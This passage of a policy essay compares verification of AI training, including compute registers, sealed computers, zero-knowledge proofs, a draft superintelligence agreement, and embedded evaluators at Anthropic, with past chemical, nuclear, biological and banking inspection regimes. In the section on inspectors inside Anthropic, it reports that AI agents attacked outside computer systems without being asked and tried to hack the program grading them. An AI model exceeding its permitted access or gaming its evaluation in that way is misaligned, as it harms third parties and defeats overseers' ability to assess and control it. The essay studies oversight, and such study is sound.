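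2. After the run, the developer loads the files for the stretches that the regulator has picked into a sealed computer that both sides have examined.
3. The computer confirms that the files match the fingerprints, repeats the calculations and counts the operations. It reports only "pass" or "fail", then erases its memory.

The fingerprints prevent the developer from changing its declared history later. The regulator learns that this history is true wherever it was tested, but never sees the files. But the test covers only the runs that the developer declared. To rule out secret runs, the regulator must also check that the declared work accounts for all the hours the chips ran, much as nuclear inspectors check that all the plutonium is accounted for.

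Building the sealed computer is the hard part, and there are two other approaches. One uses chips with confidential computing, which can sign a statement of which program they are running with a secret key. If that program only counts operations, the regulator can rely on the count. Cloud companies already sell this technology, mainly to protect customers from the cloud company itself. It is less reliable against a government that owns the chips and can take them apart. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract such keys from up-to-date Intel machines.

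The second approach, a zero-knowledge proof, needs no trusted chip. The developer's computer produces a mathematical proof that it did a calculation correctly, and anyone can check the proof without learning the inputs. Producing the proof takes far more computation than the original calculation. A 2024 method called zkLLM took almost 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Training a large model repeats a harder calculation than this hundreds of thousands of times.

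The draft agreement's commentary relies on an estimate that chip mechanisms able to withstand secret cheating by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might take only months. It reported no significant progress in the year after that estimate. Until the technology is ready, according to the commentary, inspectors would probably have to stay at the data centres or the chips would have to be switched off. A more private regime is possible in principle, but a government starting now would have to begin with a more intrusive one.

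These methods also work only for exact questions, such as how many operations a run used. Whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is a less exact question. A sealed computer could give the model a fixed set of test questions and report the score, but the result would be only as reliable as the test.

### The draft superintelligence agreement

The draft that contains the register also bans all work that makes material progress towards superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, the draft limits computing instead.

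| Training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Needs approval and may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from approved exceptions such as medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 | Banned |

The ban would cover some ordinary products, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Even in the middle range, a developer would have to give inspectors supervised access to all its code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. They could not take any data away, and the draft requires a record of who looked at what, because training data may include medical or banking details.

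None of the four older regimes routinely exposes as much private work as monitoring of AI computing would. Chemical inspectors can use software that hides a company's recipe, but under AI monitoring, two governments would read an AI company's recipe before it could start work.

Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. A set of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own one, but three standard eight-chip servers in a university basement would be over the limit. Their owner could retain ownership but might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. The limit was chosen because 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

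The limits on research would affect individuals most. Governments would ban work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with the design of better AI chips. They would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited research. To check on each other, the United States and China could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences, and that millions or tens of millions know the basics. The number of people monitored would depend on how broadly officials interpreted the draft's phrase "adjacent areas".

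These rules would single people out by what they know, rather than by nationality as deemed-export rules do. In the United States they would also face the objection to prior restraint that succeeded for a time in *Bernstein*. The authors cite American law on nuclear weapons, which treats some information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. That precedent is shaky because the courts have never settled whether the law is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine, over an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

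The draft also allows challenge inspections. A country would have 24 hours to let inspectors into a suspected site, and officials could search people as they left, which chemical inspectors may not do. Each country could face up to 20 inspections a year. However, every member of the executive council would have to agree to an inspection, and at first the only members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of itself, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention it takes 31 votes to stop one. The draft relies on the two countries' spies, and on asylum for whistleblowers, to make up for this.

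If sanctions and diplomacy failed, a member could sabotage a forbidden project, seize its chips or bomb it, even in a country that had never joined. The member would have to publish its reasons, and the council would review the attack, afterwards if necessary. This resembles the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, but governments would have agreed in advance on what was forbidden and how to check it. A country could leave with a year's notice but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters.

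In a shorter version for a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny because one to ten people might come to control superintelligence. Even if they are right, that does not make the monitoring safe, because a list of researchers and their employers would be useful to an authoritarian government whether or not anyone ever built superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest shared international control, narrow powers and openness as safeguards, but give few details.

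### Where monitoring would reach ordinary people

Monitoring moves from a few firms to the general public when a dangerous model needs only the kind of computer that people have at home. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. To keep the same abilities under control, governments would have to lower the 16-chip limit at the same rate. After four years it would be:

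16 / 3^4 ≈ 0.2 H100s

That is about the speed of the best gaming graphics card of 2025. If methods improved tenfold a year, the limit would reach that level in less than two years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers at all and call it "certainly not morally desirable". Their main reason for restricting research is that monitoring thousands of specialists now would avoid having to monitor everybody later.

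Cheaper AI makes wider monitoring necessary only if governments want to control the same abilities forever. They could instead keep the limit where it is and accept that, some years later, people at home will be able to do what only data centres can do today. They could use those years to prepare, for example by fixing weak software or screening orders for synthetic DNA. This would be reasonable for abilities that society can learn to defend against, but it would not work for an ability like Bostrom's easy nukes.

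Monitoring could also reach ordinary people through the models they use. A limit on training is based on the assumption that running an existing model is fairly safe. Scher and colleagues warn that if a trained model could cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments would also have to control how people used it, which would be more invasive. In their August 2025 draft, they judged that the models of the time were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research much, but models have improved a great deal since.

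Many AI companies already scan what their users write for signs that someone is trying to make a biological weapon. This content reveals more than a cloud company's billing records, and the companies can scan it for every user. A law requiring them to report suspicious prompts would make them monitors much like banks. It would face a serious legal challenge in Europe, where the Court of Justice struck down blanket collection of phone records in *Digital Rights Ireland* even though those records did not include the content of communications.

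Even that system does not cover published models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone can download many of them. The draft agreement lets people run these models and limits only how much further they may train them. When somebody runs one on a home computer, no company sees the prompts. A government that wanted to see them would have to put monitoring software on the computer itself.

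## Why some intrusive controls were accepted and others refused

The third premise of the argument from precedent is that those who were inspected consented. Their consent needs explaining, because governments, companies and voters have also refused controls that were no more intrusive than the ones they accepted. A government that tried to put monitoring software on home computers would probably meet fierce resistance. But letting foreign inspectors into private factories once sounded outrageous too, and chemical companies now accept about 200 such inspections a year.

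### A chemical treaty and a biological one

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. Governments tried to add some in the 1990s, soon after they had agreed on inspections in the treaty banning chemical weapons.

Chemical companies helped design their own inspections. Their representatives met officials from more than 60 countries at a conference in Canberra in 1989, and governments tested inspection methods at working plants before they finished the treaty. Companies learned how much an inspection would cost them, and negotiators found out what companies needed to keep confidential. The American trade association also had a commercial reason to support the treaty. Countries that join the treaty may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it, and the association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million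 a year in sales if the United States stayed out.

The United States nearly stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Clinton administration called off a Senate vote in September 1996 because it expected to lose. On 24 April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect, the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the required two-thirds majority. It attached 28 conditions, including a ban on sending samples to foreign laboratories.

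Talks on biological weapons inspections began in 1995. In March 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, proposed a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes and their most relevant laboratories and plants. Inspectors would have visited some of these at random, and any member could have asked for an investigation. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He argued that it would not catch cheats but would expose defence work and trade secrets. The American drug industry had lobbied against the random visits. The other governments saw little point in continuing without the United States, and the talks collapsed.

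Mahley's objection had some substance. A chemical inspector can add up tonnes bought, used and sold, but this method does not work for germs, because a few cells can grow into a large batch within days. A drug company's most valuable secret may also be a microbe that an inspector could carry away on a swab. Inspections would therefore have given less assurance than in the chemical industry and put more at risk. The American government had secrets of its own. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed several secret biodefence projects. In one, officials had built a small germ factory from ordinary commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do it.

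Later that month, somebody began posting letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The attacks did not revive the talks. In December 2001, the United States asked the other members to end the negotiating group's mandate. This suggests that fear alone does not make governments accept inspections.

### Bank customers before and after September 2001

In banking, by contrast, fear led people to oppose new controls. In December 1998 four American regulators proposed requiring every bank to find out where its clients' money came from, work out which transactions were normal for each client, and watch for unusual ones. Campaigners spread the news by email. One of the regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, received more than 250,000 comments, nearly all hostile, and many banks objected too. The regulators withdrew the proposal in March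 1999.

President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The House had passed it by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. Much of its banking section came from bills that had stalled in Congress before the attacks, so the crisis mostly increased legislators' support for ideas that officials already had.

The act's rule on identifying customers was milder than the 1998 proposal, because a bank only had to establish who a client was. In 2016 the Treasury issued the rule on company owners, which also required banks to understand the purpose of each client's account, build a risk profile and monitor the account against it. These requirements were close to what the public had rejected in 1999, but this time the Treasury received fewer than 200 comments. Banks were already doing most of it because their examiners expected it.

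It is hard to call this consent, because the people who protested in 1999 had stopped paying attention and the rule was introduced in small steps that each looked technical. As far as anyone knows, the protesters had not changed their minds.

### Test bans and missile factories

In early 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a nuclear test ban and disagreed over whether to allow three inspections a year or seven. Daley points out that no expert had derived either number from the science. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each government made a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept. The inspections would also have given each side a chance to spy.

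Twenty-four years later, the same two countries accepted far more intrusive controls under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and for thirteen years checked the traffic leaving its gate for banned missiles. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah.

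Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, wanted a cheaper arms race and was less attached to secrecy than his predecessors. The inspectors were also looking only for an object several metres long, so they could do most of their work at the gate without seeing how the factory made anything.

Soviet secrecy had also hidden American doubts about inspections. American officials had long demanded short-notice inspections of any suspicious site, probably expecting Moscow to refuse. When Gorbachev's government accepted the idea in 1987, they retreated to a shorter list of sites because they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive plants. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures a rival can also show it where to strike.

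### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most widely accepted of these agreements and also the most unequal. It lets the five countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons, while every other member agrees not to acquire any and accepts safeguards on its nuclear material.

Countries without nuclear weapons received several things in return for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepting inspections. The treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members with the technology promise to help them get it. The five nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would burden their nuclear industries while American companies escaped, so in December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the IAEA as well. Most governments had no plans for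 a bomb and gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build one. Many also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally.

Only India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea says it has left. India objected from the start that the treaty was discriminatory. The unequal terms have made the safeguards system harder to strengthen. Brazil and Egypt have not accepted the Additional Protocol, and both have complained that states without nuclear weapons are repeatedly given new duties while the nuclear-armed states keep their arsenals.

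### Which explanations fit

The table compares seven controls on four possible causes of acceptance. Several of the entries are judgements that a historian could dispute.

| Control | Outcome | Recent scare | Same duties for all | Gain for those inspected | Protection of secrets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test-ban inspections, 1963 | Refused | Cuban missile crisis | Yes | An end to rivals' tests | Weak |
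| Nuclear safeguards, 1970 | Accepted | China's first bomb, 1964 | No | Reactors, fewer armed neighbours | Strong |
| Missile-factory monitoring, 1987 | Accepted | None immediate | Yes | Removal of rivals' missiles | Strong |
| Chemical inspections, 1997 | Accepted | Tokyo sarin attack, 1995 | Mostly | Trade with members | Strong |
| Bank profiling, 1998 | Refused | None | Yes | Little | Weak |
| Biological inspections, 2001 | Refused | Anthrax letters | Yes | Little | Disputed |
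| Bank identification, 2001 | Accepted | 11 September attacks | Yes | Little | Moderate |

A scare helped only with bank identification, which Congress could impose by vote. Treaties need the agreement of the states under inspection, and a frightened state may become more protective of its secrets. Equal duties explain even less about which controls were accepted, because all three refused controls had them and nuclear safeguards, which were accepted, did not.

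Protection of secrets best explains which controls were accepted and which were refused. Some of that pattern may be reverse causation, since negotiators who want a treaty will work harder to protect secrets than those looking for a reason to leave. Material gain also seems to help, especially when countries that stay out lose something, as chemical exporters would have.

Exempting powerful states also makes agreement easier. The five nuclear powers would not have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the terms they set for others, and the US Senate might not have approved the Chemical Weapons Convention without the conditions it attached. But these exemptions later lead weaker states to refuse new duties or claim similar exemptions.

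### Who inspects under which treaties

Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for patterns across a larger set of agreements, using an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They did the work at a two-day research event in April 2026, so it is only a first look at the data.

In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other under 95 per cent of the mechanisms. International organisations supplied the inspectors for 4.9 per cent, compared with 47.4 per cent in treaties with more members. These percentages are consistent with 3 of 61 mechanisms and 18 of 38. With only three such cases in two-country treaties, the tenfold difference is imprecise, but international inspectors were clearly more common in the larger treaties. Two governments can manage visits to each other, but nearly 200 could not. A government also finds it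 harder to dismiss a neutral inspector's findings as political.

The international organisations used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. All ten promises not to interfere with a rival's satellites and other means of remote spying appeared in treaties between two countries. These promises made espionage part of the agreement, which suited rivals that would have spied on each other anyway.

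The database contains only agreements that governments reached, which limits its use as a guide to consent. It has no evidence on why the biological talks failed or what would have rescued the inspections of 1963.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international organisation for AI that would continuously monitor electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors to investigate anomalies. Some anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, whereas the chemical treaty requires a government to make an accusation first. But governments might resist losing control over when inspectors arrive. In 1963 the Soviet Union refused to accept even seven visits a year. False alarms from electricity data would also be a problem.

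### Inspectors inside Anthropic

AI companies began to accept outside inspectors in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems outside the company, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, and they also tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

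Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators about the same access as its own employees. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and study models during training. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. Next, he wanted AI companies in democracies to agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. After that, he wanted governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

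The technical case for putting evaluators inside AI companies is good. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but chemical and nuclear inspectors visit working plants for much the same reason.

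Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR sent six people. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. But it can make them remove certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) pointed out.

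Three weeks later, METR published a first report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report says that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to describe which findings depended on the missing evidence.

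Redaction is normal in inspections. The IAEA keeps most of what it learns about a nuclear plant confidential, and a British chemical company helps decide how secret its inspection report should be. But those inspectors report to an organisation that can see the evidence and act on it. METR has no such organisation above it, so readers have to trust its reading of evidence that hardly anyone else outside Anthropic can check.

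### The banking precedent

Amodei cited bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee, as a precedent for embedded evaluators. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that the supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without such enforcement, he expects AI companies to capture their monitors. He compared the embedded evaluators to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also quoted the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it.

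The history of bank supervision mostly supports Karpf. Until 2011 American mortgage lenders could in effect choose their own inspector, because taking a particular type of licence put them under an agency called the Office of Thrift Supervision. The agency was funded by fees from the lenders it supervised, so it had a reason to attract them. Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, moved to it in 2007. Another lender, Washington Mutual, provided between 12 and 15 per cent of the agency's income. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, and Congress abolished the agency in the reforms that followed.

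Legal authority isn't enough either. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its London office, even though one federal regulator had around 65 examiners working inside the bank. Examiners see only what a company shows them and what they think to ask for, and those who work beside bankers every day may come to share the bankers' assumptions.

Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators on much lower salaries might soon apply to work there. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect the same problem at an international inspectorate. They estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.

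Inspectors can be funded by the industry they inspect and still be independent. The regulator with 65 examiners at JPMorgan is funded by fees from banks, but the law requires banks to pay, and a bank cannot dismiss examiners it dislikes. A government could collect a similar fee from AI companies and assign the evaluators itself.

Under Anthropic's rules for independence, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it for money or operations. These rules are sensible as far as they go, but Anthropic's largest announced partnership tests them. In September it chose Accenture as another embedded evaluator. Accenture is a consulting firm that earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a reason to avoid findings that would frighten its clients. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion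 in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Companies can help to design inspections without choosing the inspectors. The chemical industry's trial visits shaped the inspection rules, but the OPCW employs the inspectors and selects the plants to inspect.

### A voluntary accord and binding state laws

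On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is named after the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

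The accord creates no legal duty. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The text leaves open the possibility of later laws.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, found a gap in the third layer. The accord does not define who may carry out an audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. An AI company could hire the firm that designed its safety controls to assess them, agree on a narrow set of questions, and publish a favourable report. It would have kept the same promise as a company that paid for a thorough audit. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the gap is real. Chemical inspections would have the same weakness if each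 plant could choose its inspector and decide which rooms to show.

Industry pressure had already weakened a federal plan. A draft executive order in May would have given the government 90 days to review powerful models before their release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump delayed signing it after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised him on AI, and that the final order allowed 30 days.

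Several states have passed binding rules. Since January 2026 California has required large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for incident reports. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of the largest developers, starting in 2028. The quality of these audits will depend on how officials define independence.

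*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, called for a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pace the most advanced AI more generally. Karpf suspects that Anthropic supports regulation mainly in forms that favour it over its competitors, for example by making everyone adopt practices it already has. That is probably part of the motive, but a self-interested proposal can still be a good one if somebody else writes the final rules. The chemical companies also had commercial reasons for supporting inspections, and the inspections still work.

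Trump is unlikely to sign such a law soon. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

American voters seem more willing than their president to accept rules for AI. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if development slowed. About 72 per cent wanted independent experts to carry out safety tests, and fewer chose the government or the companies. These answers suggest that the public would accept outside evaluators at large companies. The survey did not ask about inspections of smaller data centres or private computers, so it provides little evidence on whether people would accept those. Most Americans opposed the Clipper chip, which would have been installed in their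 own phones.

### First steps between the United States and China

President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed at a summit in Washington in September to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. China's state news agency, Xinhua, confirmed both in *Urgent* (2026). The two governments also agreed to strengthen military crisis communications, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

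Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that neither side had explained what kind of incident would justify using the incident channel, which some people have compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. The next round of talks was due in November, but on the 17th the governments had yet to announce a date. EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

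The hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union was easy to accept because it involved no inspection, and each government decided what to reveal and when. The two countries set it up in June 1963, while they were failing to agree on test-ban inspections.

Daley suggests a modest next step, in which each country would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body check the declarations against records of chip use. Neither country would have to limit its AI. Both might accept this if they expect the race to continue and want to avoid surprises. But if the leading country thinks a large enough lead would be decisive, it has good reason to hide its progress, and better inspection technology would not change that. The nuclear powers had a reason for restraint because each was vulnerable to the other's weapons, and countries competing in AI may not have a similar reason.

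Researchers from both countries have started on the practical questions. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn broad aims into specific claims that each side could check. They divide the methods into oversight, technical proofs and monitoring of infrastructure, and want the two countries to develop verification technology that both can trust. They accept that some methods are immature and that officials and companies would have to help test them. Trial visits in the 1980s tested chemical inspections in this way, several years before governments signed the treaty.

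An agreement would also need to offer China something, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered reactors and the chemical treaty offered trade. The obvious equivalent is advanced American chips, which China wants. The United States could sell them to data centres that accept inspections, much as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group sell equipment only to buyers under safeguards. Amodei wants to seek cooperation with China while keeping the export controls. Keeping them would preserve the American lead but withhold the most valuable thing the United States could offer in exchange for inspections.
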